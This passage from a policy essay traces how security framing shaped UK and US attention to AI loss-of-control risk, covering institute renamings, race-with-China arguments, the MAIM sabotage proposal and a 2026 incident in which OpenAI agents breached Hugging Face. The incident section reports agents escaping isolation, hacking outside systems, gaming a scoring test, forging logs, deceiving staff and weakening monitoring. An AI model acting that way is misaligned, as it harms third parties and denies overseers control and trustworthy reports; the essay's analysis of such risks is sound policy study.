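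The airplane comparison is a fair criticism of the press release, which on its own gave the impression that the government had dropped the subject of losing control of AI. But it doesn't fit the speech Kyle gave in Munich that day. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists also "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and called losing control of advanced AI catastrophic. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, to explain the new name. He began with the list from the press release and ended by repeating his Munich warning that risks might come "from the models themselves".

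What the institute did after the renaming matters more than how ministers described it. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, it planned to test models in four areas: loss of control, dual-use capabilities (those useful for both good and harm), effects on society, and the security of AI systems. After the renaming, the institute still listed "Autonomous Systems" among its risk areas, which included criminal misuse and dual-use science. Its description of that area had moved a little toward misuse, covering "the misuse of AI systems escalating out of control" as well as systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight.

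UK AISI's hiring shows no sign that the security framing displaced work on loss of control. In a post published within a month of the renaming, it advertised jobs on three technical teams. One worked on safeguards against misuse, and the other two, Control and Alignment, worked on loss of control. According to the House of Lords Library, the control team designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control. For example, an AI monitor might flag suspicious actions for a person to check. The alignment team funds research on making systems do what people intend with little or no human oversight.

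UK AISI's alignment team described its purpose in terms that Russell or Bengio could have used before the Senate. It works on AI systems that pursue a harmful course of action on their own and are "not under human control". The team wrote in a summary of its research agenda that no known technical safeguard would be reliable once AI went beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks. A government office concerned only with misuse would have had little reason to publish that assessment.

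In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on alignment and control. The government called alignment "one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time", according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and computing credits of up to £5 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. By comparison, Sunak's government had promised £100 million in 2023 for the whole taskforce from which the institute grew.

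UK AISI continued its research on control into 2026. In May, it published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. It was also reporting on how quickly models were getting better at hacking, so its published work covered both loss of control and misuse.

Ministers justified this work on security grounds. Government Transformation's *UK leads global push on safe AI with £15m Alignment Project* quotes Kyle describing alignment as "at the heart of the work" the institute had done from the beginning, and he summarized that work as safeguarding national security. In *Our priority research areas*, UK AISI asked applicants to the fund how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", and how to design systems that would not attempt them. The security framing may have protected the alignment budget by giving ministers a familiar reason to fund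 the work, or it may have been added to work that would have gone ahead anyway.

In Britain, the evidence is mostly against the view that the security framing pushed loss of control aside. The government did openly push aside concern about bias, which Kyle told Onwurah that other programs in his department would deal with. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* had reported in February 2025 that a narrow definition of safety could leave out ethical concerns such as biased decisions. Chris Sestito of the security company HiddenLayer, whom Axios interviewed, doubted that the renaming would matter much because he thought previous policy had been largely ineffective.

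The British evidence has gaps. UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, but that total doesn't show how many work on each danger. Its interim director was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, and a change of leadership can alter an institution slowly. The institute's researchers also have no power to make companies act. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, but the party had published no bill by January 2026. The lack of a bill affected misuse as much as loss of control, so it isn't evidence that one replaced the other.

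Economic growth may compete with loss of control for official attention more than misuse does. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* describes the prime minister's decision in July 2026 to break up the technology department and move the institute to the Cabinet Office. The government presented the move as part of speeding up the civil service's use of AI. Responsibility for AI strategy and adoption moved with the institute, and a new taskforce nearby would look for ways AI could help the economy.

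### The American institute

The American case looks more like displacement. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would be industry's main government contact for testing and would make voluntary agreements with developers. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that does not include loss of control.

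The word "demonstrable" favors misuse because a tester can show that a model answers questions about pathogens or breaks into a practice network, but nobody can show a permanent loss of control before it happens. Yet the standard is less strict than it sounds. When Lutnick made his statement, nobody had shown that AI helped novices do the laboratory work that a biological weapon requires, and the large trial on that question was about to begin. Researchers had already shown models deceiving people and scheming in experiments, so officials could have counted either danger as demonstrated, or neither.

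CAISI was also to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. Engineers would use many of the same methods to find a backdoor planted by a foreign government as to find a hidden goal that a model had acquired in training, but the center's remit directed that work at foreign systems. One of its first major publications, in September 2025, was an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

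However, the institute had leaned toward misuse before Lutnick changed it. In July 2024, under Biden, it published draft guidelines on managing the risk that people would misuse powerful models, but none on loss of control. Biden's order also leaned toward misuse. But in April 2024 the Commerce Department had made Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who had advised the British taskforce, the institute's head of safety. The institute therefore had expertise in loss of control, though the subject was not a large part of its published work.

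The institute also had little money to redirect. Congress had set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, a small fraction of what Britain had promised its taskforce. Axios reported in February 2025 that the institute might soon lose staff. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was relieved that it survived. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission" and credited support from both parties.

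As of March 2026 alignment was still not a priority for CAISI, judging by CNAS's recommendation that the center add it to its focus areas. CNAS specifically named deception and hidden communication by models, and it also urged the center to check whether safeguards would hold if a model turned out to be misaligned.

The American record is consistent with displacement, but it doesn't show that talk of bioweapons caused it. Lutnick objected to regulation and what he called censorship, and he kept the security work because it fitted his aims. Similarly, when the Center for AI Policy criticized the British change, it thought the term "AI safety" had become partisan in the United States because some people associated it with protecting users from emotional harm. If officials were going to cut anything labeled safety, the misuse framing may have saved part of the institute. The Trump administration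 had not rejected work on loss of control altogether, since its Action Plan the following month called for research into AI control.

### A different kind of displacement

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that the security framing pushed aside ordinary safety engineering rather than loss of control. Safety engineering is the discipline that prevents deadly accidents in aircraft and nuclear plants.

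Their argument begins with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found modern risk analysis. In Starr's division of labor, experts estimate how likely a technology is to cause harm, and society decides how much harm it will accept in return for the benefits. Engineers then have to show that a system stays within that limit. Under one common scheme, the strictest grade allows a safety system to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed, and the loosest allows between once in 10 and once in 100.

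Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing like this in AI. Companies promise that their models will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", but don't give a failure rate or define the terms. They also borrow engineers' vocabulary and change its meaning. For example, a safety case is a documented argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular job and setting, but Google DeepMind used the term for something that sets targets and counts as a safeguard. A commander can learn little from a general test of a chatbot about whether it can safely help choose military targets, just as no aviation regulator could certify vehicles in general.

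Khlaaf and Myers West are particularly worried about defense. The U.S. Defense Department set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate generative AI for military use. The task force ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation, and the department published little about the unit's testing methods. They also cite the Israeli military, which used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic in Gaza, although such models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. The errors could affect the choice of targets. When Britain's institute announced its partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* similarly warned that frontier models carry security weaknesses into defense.

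Khlaaf and Myers West consider loss of control a speculative worry, so their paper does not support people who want governments to concentrate on it. They blame both AI companies and "AI safety" organizations for using an arms race with China and fears of extinction to justify adopting AI quickly under weaker standards.

That is true of some of the people Khlaaf and Myers West cite, but not all of them. Yudkowsky and Bourgon, for example, wanted to halt work on smarter-than-human AI, and neither wanted armies to adopt chatbots faster. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves also warn of losing human control over the use of force. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio led, would call this passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising a system properly because it is too fast or complicated, or because they trust it too much. The two camps' concerns therefore overlap more than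 the paper acknowledges.

In practice, they disagree about whether traditional methods are enough. CNAS recalls that a software error in a Patriot missile battery led to the deaths of 28 American soldiers in 1991, and that Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. Such accidents led to decades of investment in testing, which works fairly well for ordinary software because engineers can trace its rules. They can't do that with a neural network, which learns its behavior from data, so Withers and his colleagues conclude that agencies need new methods. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that the military shouldn't field a system that can't meet the established standard. Both positions are reasonable, and either would slow the military's adoption of frontier models.

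### Loss of control comes back through the security services

By late 2025 security officials were raising loss of control themselves. On October 16 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said in his annual account of threats to the country that MI5 also had to prepare for autonomous AI systems that might one day escape human supervision. According to the House of Lords Library, he added that he was not predicting Hollywood scenarios and was generally optimistic about technology. AI might never "mean" to harm anyone, he said, but "it would be reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm".

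McCallum was describing a possible future risk, not a present one, but the head of an agency that deals with terrorists and spies had named a danger with no human enemy behind it. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted the remark in a question to the government about keeping advanced AI controllable, which the House of Lords scheduled for debate in January 2026.

American think tanks tried to fit loss of control into the methods that security agencies already use. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili and two colleagues borrowed a technique called indications and warning, in which intelligence analysts decide in advance what signs would precede an attack and then watch for them. One of the three, Steven Kelly, had been an FBI agent and a cybersecurity official on the National Security Council staff. They list seven signs for AI, including scheming,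 deception, self-preservation and acquiring resources without permission. They report that all seven have already appeared in experiments, research or real use.

The technique has a weakness here. Analysts know what an army looks like before it invades because they have seen invasions, but nobody has seen a large-scale loss of control, so nobody knows which of the seven signs would come before one, or how long before. The institute's two simulated crises suggest a more basic problem. In the spring of 2025, two years after the open letters, its staff concluded from them that policymakers didn't understand what a loss of control would involve. In 2026 the paper still rebutted the idea that the risk belonged to science fiction.

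The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) adapts a standard security formula, in which risk is threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence. A threat is normally a person or group with the intent and ability to do harm, and a vulnerability is a weakness they can exploit. The federation's analysts found that powerful AI systems could blur this distinction, because weak oversight of a system is a vulnerability that might turn the system itself into the threat. The formula can include loss of control only if the definition of a threat is expanded to cover AI systems.

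These papers are weaker evidence than they seem that security specialists came to worry about loss of control independently. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the CNAS paper and had long funded work on catastrophic AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, paid for the federation's report. Kelly and his co-authors had other funding, but they consulted Buck Shlegeris, whose organization, Redwood Research, studies how to control misaligned models. People who already worried about loss of control had found a way to discuss it with security specialists in the specialists' own terms. That supports the claim that the security framing could convey their concern, but it doesn't show how many officials were persuaded.

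CNAS has the most developed argument for why a security agency should care about loss of control. It argues that military use of AI has so far been limited mainly by what the systems can do, but that as they improve, the limit will be whether commanders can trust them, because an AI system is most useful when it has broad access and can act for long periods without supervision. If a model has learned the wrong objective, greater capability makes the damage worse. Withers and his colleagues also suspect that military work makes alignment harder. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, while an intelligence agency may need one that keeps secrets and deceives an enemy without ever deceiving its own operators.

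They were responding to a strategy that the Defense Department published in January 2026. The department acknowledged the problem but accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

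## What did the argument about foreign adversaries do to proposals for restraint?

The Defense Department's judgment that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment is a military version of the foreign-adversary argument. That argument supports different policies from the warnings about bioweapons, though people often group the two because both present AI as a matter of national security. A terrorist group cannot train a frontier model, so it has to get one from somebody else. A government that fears terrorists therefore has reason to test American models, restrict who can use them and discourage companies from releasing them for anyone to download. China can train its own models, so making an American company test its chatbot for advice on pathogens does nothing to hold China back, and if the tests take time, they may help China catch up.

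### One premise, several policies

The argument's premise is that China must not lead in AI. A government can widen its lead over China by slowing China down or by speeding up its own AI development.

If American companies were 12 months ahead and a new safety rule delayed them by three, their lead would shrink to nine months, which is an argument against the rule. But if a restriction on chip sales delayed Chinese developers by three months, the lead would return to 12. People who want safety rules can therefore support export controls to offset the delay, while people who dislike rules can cite competition with China as a reason to have none. Much of the disagreement is about how long a lead is long enough, which can't be determined from the fact of Chinese competition alone.

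People who want to slow China's AI development disagree about how to do it. The usual case for selling American chips to China is that Chinese companies have less reason to develop their own if they can buy American ones. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, describes a split in Trump's cabinet, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in favor of selling chips and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent more hawkish. In November 2026 Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips. He said he would accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

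Fear of rivals can also justify limits on American companies. Matheny's worry about stolen American models is a reason for the government to make developers guard their models better, even if that slows the developers down.

### How the argument worked against regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, has collected examples of people using the race with China as a reason to regulate less. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters accept risks to safety and privacy now in return for a lead that they expect will let their country set the rules later.

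Abiri's examples begin before the second Trump administration. In June 2023 Schumer warned that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead" and set the rules for AI. At a Senate hearing that year, the technology industry's main trade group said that excessive regulation would give an advantage to "authoritarian nations". Abiri also cites Amodei, who wrote in his July 2023 testimony that a pause would give the technology's power to adversaries who did not share American values.

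Amodei used China as an argument against stopping, but he also asked for mandatory tests that would apply to his own company. Abiri is therefore only half right that Amodei's framing encouraged acceleration rather than regulation. Witnesses and senators at those hearings broadly shared the belief that Leach calls AI nationalism, so a witness who wanted restraint had good reason to explain why restraint would not help China.

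Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most influential case for speed in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI, which dismissed him that spring. He argued that AI as capable as human experts could plausibly arrive by 2027, that it would soon automate AI research, and that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thought the laboratories were guarding their secrets badly, and he expected the government to take over much of the work in a national project before the end of the decade.

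Aschenbrenner took the risk of loss of control seriously. He considered aligning superintelligence an unsolved technical problem that people could easily get wrong in a rush. He argued that a country a year or two ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety, whereas a country two months ahead would have no room to slow down. He also wanted the United States to offer China a share of the benefits once it was clear who would win.

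In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AI that matches or exceeds humans at every cognitive task. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies and to give the work the highest priority in defense procurement. Like Aschenbrenner, the commission called for a race, but it proposed little on the safety work that was supposed to justify seeking a lead.

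By March 2025 the companies were writing to the new administration about its AI Action Plan. Their submissions, as Abiri quotes them, start from much the same rivalry and ask for different things:

- OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead.
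- Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, so that one national framework could protect security and let innovation thrive.
- Amazon thought that national security was best served by "technological dynamism and open markets".
- Anthropic asked for help with the power supply for data centers, but also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. It supported tighter controls on chip exports, which sit badly with open markets.

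The Action Plan adopted much of this, including the aim of keeping American dominance. That May, Senator Ted Cruz had announced a hearing by saying that the United States should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The same month, the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary to beat China.

Warnings about China helped carry a sweeping ban on state AI regulation through the House as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and California enacted its own AI law, SB 53, that September.

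Abiri's evidence is mostly public statements by politicians and companies. These show that they used the argument, but they are much weaker evidence that it changed anyone's mind. A company that dislikes regulation will cite whatever reason its audience respects, and Abiri himself thinks the reasoning survives because it suits powerful interests. Trump also had other reasons for opposing Biden's order, including the complaints about censorship that Lutnick repeated when he renamed the safety institute.

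### Does deregulation protect the lead?

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security should decide whether to regulate AI, then asks whether deregulation improves it. He argues that the case for deregulation holds only if three things are true: a lead over foreign adversaries would last, rules slow companies down meaningfully, and the speed gained by removing them would leave the country safer on balance.

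On the first point, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. If a lead disappears in months, giving up safety oversight to get it is a poor trade. The figure does not settle the matter, because a gap in benchmark scores does not measure how many months apart the systems are. Two models can score almost the same on an easy test and still be far apart on harder work.

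Abiri points to environmental standards, which he credits with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. The analogy shows that regulation need not stop innovation, but a legislator can't use it to estimate how many months a particular test would delay a company training a particular model.

Abiri borrows Amodei's division of risks into near, medium and long term, and argues that a race without rules makes each of them worse. Rivals gain the same tools for disinformation, more people gain access to help with biological weapons, and countries deploy systems they cannot control. This creates a problem for a politician who fears both China and terrorists, because if American companies release powerful models freely to outcompete China, terrorists can download them too.

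The argument also assumes that China will not restrain its own companies. Abiri finds similar reasoning in Beijing, where Xi Jinping has told officials since 2018 to seize the high ground in AI. When China issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, regulators dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing, partly to support the industry. But they kept security assessments, algorithm filings with the government and strict content controls. The content rules protect the Communist Party more than the public, but they still impose duties, and American law had no equivalent for chatbots in 2023.

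### Whether a lead buys time

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued against racing in an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*. He was answering people, including Amodei, who wanted a coalition of democracies to stay ahead and use AI to secure a lasting military advantage. Tegmark called this a suicide race rather than an arms race, which somebody can win. He argued that if developers are closer to building superhuman AI than to knowing how to control it, whichever country builds it first will be the first to lose control.

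He expected the United States and China each to impose safety standards on its own companies out of self-interest, not trust in the other, because neither government would want a domestic company to build something that could overthrow it. The two could then press other countries to adopt similar standards. If he was right, the Communist Party's obsession with control, which Americans usually cite as a reason to race, is a reason to expect restraint.

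The reply to proposals for restraint is that somebody will build the technology anyway, and that a careful country with a lead can at least stop to check its work. On this view, a country that pauses alone loses that chance and leaves the most important decisions to whoever is less careful. The argument is strong if the leader really is more careful and if a year of concentrated work could solve the problem of controlling the technology.

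It also assumes that the leader will be willing to give up some of its lead. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and its developers ask for six months to fix a model that deceives its testers. Officials who had argued for years that every month matters would have to give up half the lead just when the technology looked most valuable. They might agree if the evidence of danger were clear, but the main argument against the delay would be the one they had used to justify building the lead.

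A faster pace of research makes restraint harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), whose lead author directs the Center for AI Safety, considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up tenfold, so that a decade of progress took a year. A two-month lead would then be worth 20 months of progress at the old pace, which could be decisive against a rival. But the people supervising the work would still have only two months to understand what they had built, unless they were willing to let the same AI systems do the safety research.

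### Superintelligence Strategy

Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, former head of Google and former chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They describe rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as three threats to national security. Few texts written for a security audience give loss of control such prominence.

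Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways people could lose control of AI. Companies and armies might come to depend on AI systems so heavily that switching them off would no longer be practical. One person might deliberately release a capable system with no safeguards. Automated AI research might also move too fast for the people running it to keep up, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider this kind of loss of control "highly likely and the default" if developers proceed at full speed.

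Rivalry makes the last route more likely. During the Cold War some people preferred the risk of nuclear war to defeat by the Soviet Union, and the three authors fear that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a double-digit chance of losing control. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and a 10 percent risk is about 33,000 times higher. If two countries each ran an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19 percent.

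Hendrycks and colleagues therefore reject the commission's proposal. They picture the project as a desert compound full of top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, which satellites could see and rivals could attack. The commission did not propose such a compound, but the objection does not depend on it. They argue that China would expect either American domination or an American accident, and would have reason to stop the project before it finished.

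They turn that expectation into a policy of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The steps run from least to most severe:

1. Spies learn what a rival's developers are doing.
2. Agents or hackers secretly damage the training of a model, for instance by corrupting its data.
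3. Open cyberattacks disable data centers or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy those sites.
5. The conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage by rivals already largely deters states from seeking AI dominance, because data centers are easy to damage and hard to bury. It recommends that states make this deterrence more stable by stating in advance what would provoke each step of escalation, building data centers far from cities and allowing inspections.

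The other two parts of the strategy fit the older security arguments. Governments would try to keep AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, requiring export licenses for them, and using software that reports a chip's approximate location. They would try to compete with rivals by manufacturing more chips at home and adopting AI in their armed forces.

Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), rivalry keeps both America and China from finishing superintelligence, because each would sabotage the other's project rather than lose. The prospect of China building superintelligence is more often used to argue that America should hurry. The risk of losing control of an AI strengthens the case for sabotage, since an accident in one country would endanger the other. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities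 it would ban and nobody could verify compliance, but they expect sabotage to delay development without a treaty.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is easy to recognize. Nobody can see from a satellite whether a data center is serving a chatbot to shoppers or running AI systems that design their successors. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this difficulty and want states to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They suggest using an AI inspector, an idea they call speculative, to examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied with the rules. Their plan therefore shares the weakness they find in a moratorium, which is that compliance is hard to verify.

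Secrecy also weakens deterrence. Each side needs to know that the other is ready to act, yet the proposal's preferred method is cyberattacks that leave few signs. According to the proposal, training runs also fail unpredictably on their own, which gives saboteurs cover. A government whose training run failed might not know whether it had been attacked, and could either miss the warning or retaliate for an ordinary bug. A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to hide its most important work, which would make inspection even harder.

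Even so, the strategy is good evidence on whether a security framing can convey concern about loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of uncontrolled AI makes a race irrational, using the terms of deterrence and nonproliferation that officials know from nuclear weapons. The Action Plan that Trump published a few months later took up export controls and domestic manufacturing but not the warning against seeking dominance.

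### Pacing the frontier in 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

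The commitments reflect competitive pressure. A company can let in evaluators without falling far behind, but it can slow down safely only if its competitors do, and American companies can slow down together only if they are not worried about Chinese ones. In 2023 Amodei told senators that a pause would help adversaries. By 2026 he was asking for a slower pace, with international cooperation as part of his answer to that objection.

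Published documents suggested that the United States and China could cooperate on some AI issues. A 2025 study by Saad Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues compared more than 40 AI policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including the transparency of algorithms, the reliability of systems and the use of AI to improve safety. Agreement on those subjects would fall well short of limits on training powerful models. What governments and companies publish may also differ from what they would accept in a negotiation.

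Trump met Xi in Washington later in September, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their statements, set side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump still gave the foreign-adversary argument as his reason for not slowing down. He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

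In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". These aims were closer to the concerns of people worried about loss of control than of people worried about terrorists, though neither side had agreed to hold back a model that failed a test.

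Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. The next day in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, and said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ described the announcement as a new position for Trump, but he gave no details or date.

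Trump's two statements conflict less than they seem to. He rejected rules that international bodies might impose on American companies, but accepted an arrangement between the two leading powers. Under such an arrangement, neither power has to fear that its restraint will help the other, and people who made the foreign-adversary argument had always set that condition for restraint. It is unknown whether he meant the guardrails to constrain anything.

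The most specific result was about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This went further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the new understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and by late November neither government had explained how it would work or be monitored (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

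In the same interview, Bessent also argued for racing. He described the American lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with this competition. Fear of China still led the administration to support export controls and fast development at home, but it had not ruled out an agreement on human control.

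Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on November 22 saying he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than themselves, and that AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared the essay and called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Blumenthal had told witnesses in July 2023 that a pause was not going to happen, and Congress had still not passed one. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

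## Which concern do officials see when an AI system itself carries out an attack?

Before Trump and Xi discussed keeping AI under human control, AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools) had broken into computers that nobody had told them to enter. The categories that witnesses gave Congress in 2023 do not fit these cases well. Misuse requires a person who intends the harm, and here nobody did. But the agents were not wholly beyond control either, since in the best-documented case the company could stop them once it noticed them. An official could reasonably see such a case as a cyberattack, a company's carelessness or an early sign of machines escaping control.

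### What the agents did

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the breach to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the breach.

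OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their safeguards reduced. The main model was an internal research system. OpenAI wrote that the models "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to share a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with the logs.

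In one of the first accounts, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had gone to Hugging Face to look for the test's answers, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, but it matters for the question of control, because much of the agents' effort went into deceiving the company that was testing them. However, MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the forgery was small in scale, with successfully forged records of the agents' actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

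Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that agents running on an OpenAI model had twice acted on real outside accounts and services during the institute's tests, without needing to. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a Claude model reaching real systems during an evaluation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that Google also reported unauthorized activity by its models, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites.

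Some of the October cases did not look like hacking. Anthropic's agents tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and avoided a fee for public voter data in Georgia. OpenAI reported that agents doing ordinary internal coding had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The OpenAI case had no outside victim, so a cybersecurity agency would have had no break-in to investigate, but it is the closest of these cases to what Bengio and Russell described to the Senate in 2023.

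### Where a test for misuse became a failure of control

The Hugging Face attack began during the kind of test companies run because they fear misuse. OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual safeguards to find out how much it could help a criminal. Those safeguards protect against hostile users, but no hostile user was involved in this test.

An earlier decision by OpenAI shows that a company can recognize a model's hacking risk without applying safeguards against misalignment. According to a letter from 29 House Democrats, published by Representative Casar's office (2026), OpenAI released a model in February that it rated high-risk for hacking. Its own policy called for safeguards against misalignment in such a model. OpenAI left them out on the grounds that the model could not act autonomously for long periods, although it had acknowledged that it lacked good tests for that ability.

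The timing of the attack also confirmed MIRI's 2024 warning that oversight just before release can come too late. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that carried out most of the attack in July, so the reviews Trump had set up in June would probably not have covered it.

Negligence explains much of what happened. OpenAI's own report described several warning signs in the weeks before the attack that the company missed or did not act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The New York Times reported in September that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If that is right, it resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 example of Uber, where competition led engineers to switch off a brake.

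But careful engineering might not have been enough. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Researchers quoted in Axios's *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

### Four letters to Sam Altman

Members of Congress began writing to Altman within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, who lead the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, requested a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Casar and his colleagues followed with a letter on August 10, and Blumenthal wrote on September 9 (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Hawley, who by then chaired a homeland-security subcommittee, also sent a letter, opening an investigation. The table sorts phrases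 from the four letters.

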